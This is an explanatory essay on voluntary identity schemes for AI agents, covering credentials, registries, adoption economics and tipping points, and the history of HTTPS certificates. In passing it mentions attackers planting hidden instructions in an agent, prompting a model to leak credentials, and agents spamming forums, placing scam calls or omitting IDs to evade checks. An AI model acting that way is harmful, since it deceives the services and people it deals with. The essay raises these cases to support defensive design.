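# Why voluntary registries and identity standards for AI agents succeed or fail

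## What is an identity scheme for AI agents, and what counts as success?

An identity scheme for AI agents is a set of technical rules, usually backed by one or more organisations, that lets software prove to strangers what it is, who runs it or what it may do. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe an AI agent as an AI system that can plan and carry out interactions in an open-ended environment, for example by making phone calls or buying goods online. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent acts on systems that belong to other people, who often cannot tell which software they are dealing with or whether anyone authorised it to be there.

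Several standards bodies are working on the problem. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's protocols. In September 2026, one of its working groups took over *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, who work at companies including Okta and OpenAI. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed a demonstration project. Companies also run their own registries and payment protocols. Most of these schemes are voluntary. An agent's operator can decline to enrol and a website can decline to check, so even a technically sound scheme may have no effect.

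### One hotel booking

Suppose a user tells an agent to book a hotel room for two nights and spend no more than €300. The user is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The agent operator is the company that runs the agent and can be held responsible for it. That company may rent its language model from another company, the model developer, which has no dealings with the hotel. The hotel's website is a relying party, which means it receives claims about the agent and has to decide what to do based on them. The payment company is also a relying party, because it must decide whether the cardholder agreed to the charge.

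The booking can go ahead without any identity scheme. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), agents often impersonate their users by operating a web browser, without the services they visit being able to tell. The user could also put a card number and the budget in the agent's instructions. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) object in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that keeping to the budget then depends on the agent being reliable and nobody tricking it. They would rather have the booking service store the card and enforce the limit, for an agent that has shown it acts for that customer. Technology and payment companies have begun to build systems for purchases by agents. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists a checkout standard from OpenAI and Stripe, a Visa protocol that authenticates agents to merchants, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records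 the user's consent in signed authorisations tied to the contents of one transaction.

Identity matters most when a booking goes wrong. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket they have no right to cancel. Without linked records of who asked whom for what, the user cannot show which of the three agents was at fault, and so has no particular party to ask for a refund.

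### Which software, who answers, what authority

The hotel might want to know which software is making the request. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) show in *AI Identity* that this is difficult because the trained model, the configured agent (the model plus its instructions and tools) and the running process are separate things to identify. One configuration may run as thousands of processes at once. If an attacker has fed hidden instructions to one process, the hotel can't use the product's name to block only that process.

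Or the hotel might want to know who is responsible for the agent. Agents have no legal standing, so someone else must compensate for any damage they cause. Chan and colleagues call the link between an agent and a legal person "identity binding", and compare it to a number plate, which connects a car to its driver through a registry. The link need not be public. An intermediary could hold the name and release it only for a legal claim, much as internet providers can share customer details in a criminal investigation.

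Then there is authority: whether this user really asked for a room, and up to what price.

Proving one of these points does not prove the others. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) points out that a cryptographic key alone guarantees neither the operator's real-world identity nor the integrity of the agent's code. The same model can also produce different outputs from the same input, so Otsuka and colleagues argue that a credential can establish what an agent is without establishing what it will do next.

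### Keys, signatures and credentials

NIST's *Glossary* defines an identifier as something that refers to exactly one entity within a given context. "HotelBot-4417" could be an identifier for an agent. Any program can put that string in a request, so the string alone doesn't prove which agent sent it. Kasselman and colleagues therefore require a cryptographic link between the identifier and the agent that presents it.

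The link depends on a key pair, two related numbers that software generates together. The agent operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a booking request, the operator's software computes a digital signature from the request and the private key. The hotel's software then tests the signature against the request and the public key. If the test succeeds, the holder of the private key signed the request and nobody has altered it since. A signature does not hide the request's contents. It also does not prevent replay, in which an eavesdropper could resend a copy of the signed request, so practical schemes add expiry times or single-use numbers.

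So far the hotel knows only that the request came from the holder of some key. To learn whose key it is, the hotel needs an issuer, which checks applicants and signs credentials. A credential is a statement that a particular key belongs to a particular agent or company. Certificate authorities are the issuers for websites. If the hotel trusts the issuer, it can deal with an operator it has never heard of.

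An attestation is a signed claim about some property of an agent, such as who runs it or what software it uses. Kasselman and colleagues describe systems that gather evidence for such claims, such as measurements of whether the software is intact, before issuing a credential. They advise that credentials expire quickly, so that a stolen one is of little use. They also bar the language model itself from accessing the credentials, since an attacker might prompt it to disclose them.

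A registry is a list in which others can look up the keys, owners or descriptions that go with an identifier. One example is the MCP Registry, a catalogue of servers that offer tools and data to AI systems. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) reports that the registry's publishers log in with an account at GitHub, the code-hosting site, and that those publishing under a company's domain name must also place a code in that domain's public records. These checks prove that publishers control the account and any domain they use, but not that their listings' descriptions are true.

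Authentication means checking that a visitor is who or what it claims to be, and authorisation means deciding what that visitor may do. The hotel's website authenticates the agent when it verifies the signature and the credential. It applies authorisation when it accepts a booking of €280 for this customer and refuses one of €900. For agents the two have to work together, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends an access token, a kind of digital pass, that contains both the user's identity and the agent's. The hotel's records then show from the outset that software acted, and for whom. Many organisations do not yet identify agents this clearly even internally. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys, which work like a common password, so the organisation cannot tell which agent used them.

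NIST's proposed project would help with part of the problem. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask separately how to identify agents, authenticate them, authorise them and link them to the people who delegated the task. But they confine the first phase to agents inside enterprises, where an organisation has more control over the agents and the systems they use. They leave external agents from untrusted sources, such as the hotel's visitor, for later.

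### The case for agent IDs

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed an ID for each running instance of an AI system (roughly one chat session). The ID would hold an identifier and a set of attributes, such as documentation of the system, a record of past incidents, or links to other agents the instance has created. They compare this to an aircraft's tail number, which a regulator can use to find that plane's maintenance history. Agents already use access tokens, but a token identifies a user or device to one service and cannot connect an agent's activity across several.

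For the hotel to rely on such an ID, the ID must have arrived unaltered, its stated author must be the real one, and the agent presenting it must be the instance it was issued to, not an impostor that copied it. Chan and colleagues show how existing technology could secure all of that. The hotel must also trust the author, and the attributes in the ID must be accurate, but they don't address how to establish either. This is a large omission because a perfectly verifiable ID can contain a false description.

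The paper describes three scenarios in which IDs could help. In the first, an agent malfunctions and spams discussion forums. A forum can revoke the agent's token, but the agent moves on to the next service. With a common ID, several services could report the same agent to the company that runs it, which could shut it down. In the second, a user is about to pass sensitive data to a stranger's agent. An auditor first checks that agent's history for hidden instructions from an attacker and, if it finds none, adds a certificate to the agent's ID, which the user sees before sharing the data. In the third, a user's agent creates sub-agents to make scam phone calls, and the police trace the calls back through linked IDs. The paper acknowledges that the police could already follow internet addresses, so IDs might only save them time, and that a scammer could pick a provider that does not issue IDs.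 All three scenarios are hypothetical, and nobody had measured the benefit.

*IDs for AI Systems* argues that agent operators would present IDs because other parties want them and can apply pressure. Governments could require banks to ask for IDs in large transactions. Websites could slow down agents without one, or build tools that work only for agents with one. Large companies could avoid unidentified agents, and software could warn people about them, as browsers warn about websites without valid certificates. Nearly all of the incentive comes from these outside parties, since operators themselves gain little from an ID. The pressure therefore works only if those parties care enough to act and can recognise the IDs. Special tools may also become less attractive over time. In 2024 agents handled ordinary web pages badly, which made a purpose-built interface appealing, but a year later Chan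 and colleagues warned that agents might soon cope with pages made for humans and that the chance to steer them elsewhere could pass.

Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with IDs, for activities where agents can do the most damage, such as moving large sums of money or contacting people. They wanted services to keep admitting agents without IDs. They worried that innocent users could be accused after someone steals an ID, and that people who run their own agents might be locked out. They were also concerned about privacy.

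### Identification for what?

Flanagan (2026), a digital identity consultant, attended an IETF meeting where several groups discussed how to identify AI agents. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, dated 1 December 2026, Flanagan asked the more basic question of why anyone wants to identify them.

One reason is liability. If the agent overspends, somebody has to work out which parties took part, what authority each had and what each did. Another is better service, which requires far less information. The hotel may only need to know that its visitor is an agent in order to send prices as data instead of a page of photographs. For security, the hotel has to tell legitimate requests from malicious ones, but a service can sometimes establish that an agent has authority to act without learning who gave it. Some businesses may also want to detect agents for commercial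 reasons, because an agent can compare prices and pay without its user ever seeing an advertisement or an upgrade offer. Flanagan concludes that these purposes require very different information, and that some may not require the agent's identity at all.

The ability to link an agent's activity across services is the main attraction of agent IDs, but it is also the main threat to privacy. Users lose privacy when a party learns more than it needs. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller who wants a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and allows for a job interview their current employer doesn't know about. No single party to the booking needs all of these details, but common identifiers could let someone combine them. A partial remedy is the pairwise pseudonymous identifier, which NIST defines as a meaningless string that an identity provider creates for use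 at one relying party only. The hotel would recognise a returning customer but could not match its records with the airline's. But the forums in the malfunction scenario would then be unable to match their records, unless the issuer did it for them.

### Four levels of success

Because identity schemes have different purposes, the number of registered agents is a poor measure of success. Success has four levels, and a scheme can stall at any of the first three.

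| Level | In the hotel example | A scheme that stops there |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment: parties join | The agent operator obtains a credential | ORCID numbers for researchers, for which Chan and colleagues see no reliable way to verify a person's claim to a number |
| Checking: relying parties verify | The website tests the signature and credential | A website that logs the result and treats every visitor alike |
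| Consequence: verification changes how someone is treated | Verified agents can book, others wait or pay by another route | Age checks on alcohol, where the shop turns away a minor and an adult buys the bottle instead |
| Effect: the harm aimed at falls | Fraudulent bookings decline | None: the scheme has done its job |

Enrolment is the easiest level to measure, since the issuer or registry holds the figures. Measuring effect is hardest because it requires comparing the harm before and after and ruling out other causes. A scheme can have high enrolment and still have a bad result. TRUSTe, later TrustARC, sold privacy seals to websites and claimed to verify their policies, but often didn't. Chan and colleagues cite 2009 research that found sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

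### Degrees of voluntariness

Operators can face different degrees of pressure to join a voluntary scheme. At one end, an agent operator enrols because it sees some advantage, and it loses nothing by staying out. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends an experiment that applies slight pressure by giving agents without an ID slower access. A website can also refuse agents without an ID outright. If a single small hotel does this, the agent can book elsewhere. But if the refusal comes from a gatekeeper, a relying party or intermediary so large that others cannot do without it, enrolment becomes a condition of market access even though no law requires it. Encrypted web connections became the norm in a somewhat similar way. Chan and colleagues note that no central authority enforced them, but browsers, search engines and other organisations pushed for them together.

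A mandate, at the far end of the range, is a legal duty to identify oneself or to check the identity of others. The duty can fall on someone other than the agent's operator. If a law made banks demand an ID for large transfers, an operator could legally go without one but could not move large sums. Even without a law, Chan and colleagues concede, agents with IDs might come to deal mainly with one another, and users "may have no choice" but to accept the loss of privacy. Adoption figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the penalty for staying out. Where a gatekeeper requires enrolment, high adoption is at least as much evidence of the gatekeeper's power as of the scheme's merits.

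## Why would anyone adopt an identity standard before others have?

The first agent operator to obtain a credential gains nothing from it if no website checks credentials, and the first website to check gains nothing if no agent has one. Economists say a product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a telephone does. Katz and Shapiro (1985) observed in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* that many products have this property.

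Two decades later, Ozment and Schechter applied the idea to internet security in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (2006). Their model shows how a technology that would benefit everyone can fail to attract its first users, and why technologies that prove identity are harder to get started than most.

### Benefit, cost and the tipping point

In Ozment and Schechter's model, each user i faces a fixed cost cᵢ of adopting, such as the price of a certificate and the staff time to install it. The benefit bᵢ(A) depends on A, the set of users who have adopted, including user i. They assume that this benefit never falls when others join. User i adopts once bᵢ(A) is greater than cᵢ, and not before, because waiting carries no penalty. A technology can therefore spread without help only if users could join in some order in which each user's benefit exceeds their cost when they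 join. Often no such order exists, because the first user would bear the full cost for almost no benefit.

To turn this into curves, Ozment and Schechter assume that all users get the same benefit and that it depends only on x, the share of users who have adopted. Under Metcalfe's law, which counts the possible connections in a network, each user's benefit rises in a straight line with adoption. Odlyzko and Tilly argued that each additional member adds less than the one before. Ozment and Schechter follow them and use

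B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), with Q = eᴹ − 1,

where ln is the natural logarithm and M is the benefit to each user when everybody has adopted. The constant Q makes the curve reach exactly M at full adoption.

Suppose M is 3 and adoption costs 1. Q is then about 19.1. When 5% of users have adopted, each gets a benefit of 0.67, which is less than the cost, so nobody else joins. Benefit equals cost when ln(1 + 19.1x) = 1, or x = (e − 1)/19.1, which is about 9%. This is the tipping point, the share of adopters above which the next user gains from joining even without outside help. Above it, each new user raises the benefit for the next one, and adoption grows to 100%. Below it, adoption stalls, even though every user would be better off by 2 if all of them adopted.

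These numbers are only illustrative and depend heavily on the formula. With Metcalfe's straight line, the same benefit and cost would put the tipping point at 33%.

### Why proving identity is harder

Suppose the hotel receives an unsigned booking request in the name of a well-known travel company. The request is a forgery if the company signs all its requests, but it may be genuine if the company hasn't adopted signatures, and the hotel usually doesn't know which is the case. If the hotel accepts unsigned requests, a forger can just leave out the signature, so checking signatures achieves very little. If it refuses them, it turns away every honest customer whose agent doesn't sign yet.

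Ozment and Schechter treat this lost contact as an extra cost of adopting, which is highest at the start and disappears once everyone has joined. They draw it as a curve but give no formula. A cost of 4(1 − x) has the right shape. Adding it to the example makes the total cost 5 − 4x and raises the tipping point from 9% to about 61%.

| Share of users who have adopted | Benefit | Basic cost | Basic cost plus lost contact |
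|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 4.80 |
| 9% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.64 |
| 25% | 1.75 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 50% | 2.36 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 61.4% | 2.54 | 1.00 | 2.54 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model leaves out agents that would be worse off for being recognised. For example, a shop may not want visits from an agent that compares prices, and can block the agent once it identifies itself. Suppose that being blocked costs the agent's operator 2.5. Even at full adoption, the operator's costs would then be 3.5 against a benefit of 3, so it would never join. A fraudster would also stay out if identification led to exclusion, but might enrol in order to look trustworthy, which is the problem of adverse selection. The model doesn't cover this either, because attackers appear in it only as the reason people want security.

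Ozment and Schechter propose solving the problem of unsigned messages by letting adopters announce themselves. The travel company could publish a signed statement in the domain name system, the internet's address directory, that all its agents sign their requests. The hotel could then refuse unsigned requests made in that company's name and keep accepting them from everyone else. It would no longer lose contact with visitors that haven't adopted signing, and the tipping point in the example would return to 9%. This requires domain owners to adopt DNSSEC first, the standard for signing domain records, which has its own tipping point. The statement also protects the hotel only from visitors that claim a particular name. It doesn't help against an agent that names no operator or poses as a person using a browser, because the hotel has no claim to check.

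Email administrators describe much the same incentives. Hu, Peng and Wang (2017) contacted the administrators of 4,000 popular domains for *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols*, to ask why so few used the protocols that show where an email really came from. Nine took part. One said that a domain that publishes its authentication records mainly protects other providers' customers, and two said that domains without records generally suffered no penalty. The participants' own systems fit this account. Of the eight services the researchers measured, seven checked incoming mail with all three main protocols, but only three published both of the records that the researchers could look up.

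Hu and colleagues also redrew the Ozment–Schechter curves for email. In their version, the cost of dealing with unauthenticated mail never falls to zero, because forwarding and mailing lists can make legitimate messages fail authentication. The study interviewed only nine volunteers, so it cannot show how common their views were, and the interviews took place before large mailbox providers began to require authentication. Agent operators face a similar imbalance because they gain little from an ID themselves.

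### Six ways past the tipping point

Ozment and Schechter list six remedies. Some change the curves, and others move enough users along them at once.

| Remedy | Effect on the curves | In the example with a basic cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Global mandate | A penalty for staying out raises the benefit of joining at every level of adoption | The penalty must exceed 1 to move the very first user |
| Partial mandate | The penalty raises the benefit for a chosen group only | The group must make up more than 9% of users |
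| Bundling | A second product adds its own benefit and cost | The second product must be worth at least 1 more than it costs, even to early users |
| Adoption inside one organisation | The curves stay put, and one organisation moves all its members together | The organisation must contain more than 9% of users |
| Coordination | The curves stay put, and a coalition agrees to move together | The coalition must contain more than 9% of users |
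| Subsidy | The cost line drops | Halving the cost lowers the tipping point to 3.4% |

Fax machines first spread within organisations, as companies bought them to connect their own offices. SSH, a protocol for controlling remote computers securely, spread the same way. Its users mostly connected to their own organisation's servers, so an administrator could switch everyone over and the organisation would get nearly the full benefit at once. SSH software also kept a record of which servers had identified themselves before, which reduced the problem of not knowing who had adopted it.

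Adoption inside organisations doesn't always spread further. Many companies used IPsec, a standard for encrypting and authenticating internet traffic, to connect staff to the company network. This worked just as well whether or not outsiders adopted IPsec, and it did little to encourage them to do so. NIST's proposed project on agent identity, which starts with agents inside enterprises, could also lead to little adoption outside them.

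A mandate that covers only some users can also fail to spread a standard to the rest. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use authenticated web connections, and merchants and banks widely adopted them. But Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 website certificates in 2006, when .com alone had 40 million registered names.

A subsidy works poorly when the main drawback of adopting a standard is lost contact. If a government paid the whole basic cost in the example, a hotel that checked strictly would still turn away every agent without a credential, and the tipping point would fall only from 61% to 44%. Free software for signing and checking requests is useful, but the hotel can't use it to tell honest unsigned visitors from forgers.

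A mandate can leave some adopters worse off even when society gains, so a government has to pay their costs or deal with their resistance. Ozment and Schechter point out that getting the winners to compensate the losers is often hard because the gains are spread over so many users. They expected a partial mandate, bundling and subsidised software to be enough together to get signed domain records adopted, but that was too optimistic.

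### Waiting for each other

Users in this model respond only to adoption they can already see. Earlier economists studied firms that have to guess what others will do. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) asked whether an industry can remain stuck with an inferior standard when a better one is available. They found that it cannot if all firms have the same preferences and complete information, but that it can if information is incomplete, which they called excess inertia. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) showed that early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the costs when a transition has to be gradual. They also described the opposite danger, excess momentum, which can arise because a new standard strands users of the old one.

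*Architectural innovation* (2012) explains failed upgrades to the internet's core protocols as a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone would prefer the stag, but a cautious hunter who doubts that the others will take part will hunt a hare instead. A hotel chain might agree that agent credentials are a good idea and still put off paying for them because it doubts that agent operators will adopt them.

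Some economists doubt that such traps are common. Liebowitz and Margolis, whose work Ozment and Schechter discuss, accept that network effects are everywhere but see little evidence that they cause markets to fail. They think property rights, private negotiation or government intervention can usually lead each party to take the wider benefits into account. If they are right, an identity scheme may stall because it is worth less than it costs. Low adoption alone doesn't show whether that or a trap is the cause.

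### Who goes first

The simplified model depends only on the number of adopters, so the 9% in the example could be anyone. Chan, Dash and colleagues (2006), in *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols*, tested how much the choice of early adopters matters. The internet's networks use BGP to tell each other where to send traffic, and a dishonest network can use it to divert other people's data. The researchers simulated the spread of several versions with better security. In each round, a network adopted if doing so would immediately increase its security by more than a fixed cost. They measured security as the probability that a single attacker could not divert the traffic passing through that network.

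When the 25 best-connected networks adopted first, one secure version spread almost everywhere if the cost of adoption was below 2.3 percentage points of added protection, and almost nowhere if it was higher. Every simulation had a similarly sharp threshold. The 25 networks could also sustain adoption at a higher cost than all US government networks or all US educational networks could, though each of those groups had about ten times as many members. The authors warn that they cannot convert the threshold into money or use it as a forecast.

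In *The Diffusion of Networking Technologies*, Goldberg and Liu (2012) looked for the smallest group of early adopters that would lead all other networks to adopt. They objected that classic models ignore who is connected to whom, which matters because some technologies work between two networks only if every network on the path between them has adopted. Scattered adopters may therefore be of no use to one another. In their model, a network adopts only if it would then belong to a large enough connected group of adopters. Finding the smallest starting group is computationally hard, but they designed an algorithm that guarantees a limit on how far its answer is from the best one.

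For agents, a count of adopters can therefore be misleading. The simplified Ozment–Schechter curves give a gatekeeper, such as a large payment company, the same weight as a small hotel. They also put everyone into one population, whereas agent operators and websites are separate groups, each waiting for the other to adopt. Ozment and Schechter recognise this pattern in signed domain records and compare it to video recorders and rental shops, where people bought recorders when there were films to rent and shops stocked films when people had recorders.

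### What successful protocols had in common

Thaler and Aboba (2008) drew on experience instead of a formal model, comparing eight cases of success and failure in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* They wrote it for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that works alongside the IETF. The document is also known as RFC 5218, after the numbered series in which the IETF publishes its standards and advice.

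Thaler and Aboba concluded that a protocol's success depends most on meeting a real need and giving early adopters some benefit before the rest of the internet adopts it. Ideally, every organisation that has to change something benefits enough to justify the change. Network address translation, which lets several devices share one internet address, met both conditions. Anyone short of addresses could install it without asking anyone else. Inter-domain multicast, a method for sending one stream to many receivers across different networks, met neither very well. Every router along the path had to support it, while most of the benefit went to the applications.

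Technical quality had little effect on whether protocols initially succeeded. WEP, an early encryption system for wireless networks, used its cipher badly and protected networks poorly. It spread anyway, because there was no alternative and each network could switch it on independently. On the four levels of success, WEP achieved enrolment without much effect. Security flaws rarely held a protocol back at first, since attackers often took an interest only once it was common. An agent identity scheme could therefore spread widely before anyone discovered how easy it was to cheat.

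Chan, Dash and colleagues disagree in part. They argue that a benefit to early adopters is neither necessary nor sufficient for wide adoption, because adoption also depends on costs and on who the potential adopters are. The strength of the protection could matter too. When they assumed a realistic attacker who could see only the routing messages sent to it, the versions that protected the whole route could spread at costs up to ten times higher than weaker versions could.

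The eight cases are a weak test of the board's conclusions, since Thaler and Aboba say that they included enough to support their argument and that many others would have served equally well. McQuistin and colleagues (2021) ran a broader check in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*. They started from 251 IETF specifications that experts had labelled as widely deployed or not, and analysed 155 of them in more detail. Specifications were more likely to be deployed if they added value to other protocols, had no established rival, or required changes only at the two ends of a connection. They were less likely to be deployed if they might require changes across the whole internet. McQuistin and colleagues think these results broadly support the board's conclusions. However, they tested nearly fifty features with a lenient significance threshold, so a few of the associations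 are probably due to chance.

Another analysis of IETF specifications is less encouraging for identity schemes. In *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?*, Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin (2015) found that among new application and transport protocols, extensions aimed at security were the most likely to fail. They called their results preliminary.

Thaler and Aboba advise waiting five to ten years before calling an average protocol a failure. Every protocol starts without supporting software, networks that run it or applications that use it, so their absence early on proves little. *IDs for AI Systems* was published only in 2024, so by this rule low adoption at the end of 2026 is weak evidence against agent identity schemes. The rule also makes it easy to defend a failing scheme, so it is worth looking for early signs of success or failure, such as whether the first adopters gain anything.

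### Planning the change

Nine years later the board returned to the subject in RFC 8170, *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017). Thaler recommends that planners start with what people already use and explain what each party stands to gain. They should divide the change into phases with criteria for moving on, decide how to measure success, prepare a fallback, and reach people who do not follow the IETF. Thaler also warns that wishful thinking can distort the analysis of incentives. Anyone planning an identity standard for agents would have to explain honestly why an operator whose agents already get into most websites should pay to be identified.

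It is impractical to replace an old mechanism everywhere on the internet at once, so old and new usually have to coexist. Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), which lets routers signal congestion without discarding data, shows how a change of defaults can help a new mechanism spread. Early attempts to use it in the 2000s crashed some home routers, and firewalls began to block it. Then Linux and Windows servers started to accept ECN whenever a client asked for it, without asking for it themselves. This carried almost no risk, and support among the million most popular web servers rose from near zero in 2008 to 65% in late 2014. Web server software could likewise check an agent's signature whenever one is present and admit unsigned requests as before. More websites would then check signatures, but an agent's operator would gain nothing from signing until websites treated signed requests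 differently.

IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, was still spreading 21 years after its publication. South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives, and Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support it. Thaler reports that few of these measures were valuable enough to drive significant deployment. Coordinated events worked better. On World IPv6 Day, competing companies switched it on together, so none had to fear losing customers to a rival if something went wrong. They had agreed to switch back afterward, but some found no problems and left it on. A later launch event asked websites to enable IPv6 permanently and large internet providers to enable it for at least 1% of their users.

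Such events depend on a small number of large companies taking part. They also don't remove the need to run two mechanisms side by side, which lets an attacker choose the weaker one or pretend not to support the stronger. If services keep admitting agents without IDs, as *IDs for AI Systems* recommended, a malicious agent can get in by leaving its ID out.

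## How did website certificates become nearly universal?

HTTPS is the encrypted and authenticated form of the protocol that carries web pages. Netscape introduced it in the 1990s, but websites were slow to adopt it. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) report in *Let's Encrypt* that by January 2019 one issuer alone had 91 million unexpired certificates. For most of this time, an impostor could avoid the certificate check by setting up a site without HTTPS, just as a malicious agent can leave out its ID. Browsers began to address this problem only after much of the web had adopted certificates.

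### How a browser checks a website

When a user opens the hotel's website for the first time, the page doesn't show whether the server belongs to the hotel or to someone who has tampered with the connection. The browser relies on a root list, which holds the public keys of the certificate authorities that the maker of the browser or operating system has approved. Increment, a software engineering magazine, notes that Apple's, Google's and Mozilla's lists differ slightly.

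An authority uses its root key to sign a certificate for an intermediate key, then uses the intermediate key to sign website certificates, forming a certificate chain. The hotel's server sends its own certificate along with the intermediate one. The browser checks that the hotel's certificate names the right domain and hasn't expired, that the intermediate key signed it, and that a key on the root list signed the intermediate certificate. The server must also prove that it holds the matching private key, since anyone can copy a certificate. The authority can keep its root key offline and use only intermediate keys day to day. If a thief steals an intermediate key, browsers can block that key without discarding the root.

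Certificates come in three grades. For domain validation, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain name, for example by asking them to place a random code at a certain address on the website. For organisation validation, the authority also checks public business registration documents. Extended validation involves stricter checks of the legal entity and can take weeks. All three provide the same encryption, and browsers give pages the same technical privileges under each.

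Certificates had a major advantage over the schemes in the tipping-point model because browsers had certificate checking built in. A hotel that bought a certificate could use it with almost every visitor from the first day. Only websites still had to join, and they had little reason to hurry because browsers also opened pages without HTTPS.

### From a third of page loads to nearly all of them

Google has long published the share of Chrome page loads that use HTTPS. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that this share rose from around 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then levelled off. For public websites alone, the share in October 2025 was nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac. In October 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) described the "overwhelming majority" of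 Chrome's connections as HTTPS.

Most of what remains is traffic to private addresses, such as the 192.168.0.1 that people type in to configure a home router. Many networks use that same address for different devices, so it has no single owner for a certificate authority to validate.

Several changes could explain the rise.

| Change | When | Effect on a website |
|---|---|---|
| Search ranking | August 2014 | Google gave HTTPS sites a slight advantage in its results |
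| Reserved browser features | From 2015 | Some functions worked only on encrypted pages |
| Free automated certificates | December 2015 | Let's Encrypt removed the price and most of the work |
| Automatic HTTPS from hosting companies | From 2016 | Many small sites got a certificate without asking |
| "Not Secure" labels | January 2017, extended in July 2018 | Chrome marked unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and later all unencrypted pages |
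| Permission prompts | 2026 | Chrome asks users before it opens an unencrypted public site |

The search advantage was small. When Google announced it, it expected fewer than 1% of searches to be affected. Browsers put more direct pressure on some sites by reserving features for encrypted pages. Chrome stopped giving unencrypted pages a user's location in 2016, and the main browsers supported HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's protocol, only over encrypted connections. A site that wanted either feature needed a certificate, whatever its owner thought about security.

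### Let's Encrypt and the hosting companies

In 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain. The site's administrator also had to generate keys, prove control of the domain, wait for the certificate and configure the server. Usability studies found that installation alone often took more than an hour. The administrator had to repeat the work whenever the certificate expired. Aas and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured. Sites let about 20% of trusted certificates lapse before renewing them.

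Let's Encrypt is a non-profit certificate authority whose founders came from Mozilla, the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. It issues only domain-validated certificates, because software can perform the whole check. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, completes the challenge, installs the certificate and later renews it. Certificates last 90 days, partly to make renewing them by hand so tedious that administrators will automate it. StartCom had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, but Aas and colleagues say that nobody before them had combined free certificates with full automation. Free certificates and automation depend on each other, because an authority can't afford to give away millions of certificates if employees have to check them, and server software can't easily renew a certificate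 if someone has to pay each time.

The organisation behind Let's Encrypt had only 13 full-time staff in May 2019. Changelog's *Securing the web with Let's Encrypt* reports that it had issued 100 million certificates by June 2017 and a billion about two and a half years later. These totals exaggerate its reach, since a site that renews every 90 days uses at least four certificates a year. The 538 million certificates it had issued by January 2019 covered 223 million domain names. Automation seems to have made renewal more reliable. Among the million most popular sites, 2.2% of those with a Let's Encrypt certificate were serving an expired one, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites.

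Many of these sites' owners never made a decision about certificates. Around 200 hosting companies built Let's Encrypt into their services, and some switched it on for every customer. About half of all domains with a Let's Encrypt certificate got it through cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies offer customers. One hosting group, Unified Layer, accounted for 27% of the publicly accessible names. In *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt*, Manousis, Ragsdale and colleagues (2016) had already found, from records of more than 18 million certificates, that a small number of domains had acquired a large number of them.

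Some customers of large cloud companies rent servers and install their own certificates, so a concentration of certificates among a few hosts does not always mean that the hosts chose to provide them. Even so, Aas and colleagues estimate that 34% of Let's Encrypt names come from the few largest companies that provide certificates automatically to all their customers.

### Warnings

For years, Chrome showed a padlock on encrypted pages and no warning on unencrypted ones. It then began labeling pages without HTTPS "Not Secure", but the label was a weak penalty. DeBlasio and colleagues point out that users can overlook it, that it appears only after the connection has exposed their data, and that it never appears when an unencrypted address immediately redirects to an encrypted one.

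The permission prompt fixes these problems by stopping the user before the browser connects. It would have been intolerable in 2015, when more than half of page loads were unencrypted, but by 2025 it was a minor nuisance. When Google tried the setting on a small percentage of Chrome users, the median user saw less than one warning a week, and 95% saw fewer than three. Before changing the default, Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page loads. According to *HTTPS by default*, many of them could have switched to HTTPS without much difficulty but had never paid attention to the problem.

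### Which cause mattered most?

The permission prompt could not have caused the rise, because it arrived years after HTTPS use had levelled off. The search advantage was probably not enough by itself, since most page loads were still unencrypted in 2015. The label on all unencrypted pages also came late. By early 2019, about half a year after Chrome introduced it, the HTTPS share had already reached 72–95%. But Google had announced the label well in advance, so some sites probably switched before it appeared.

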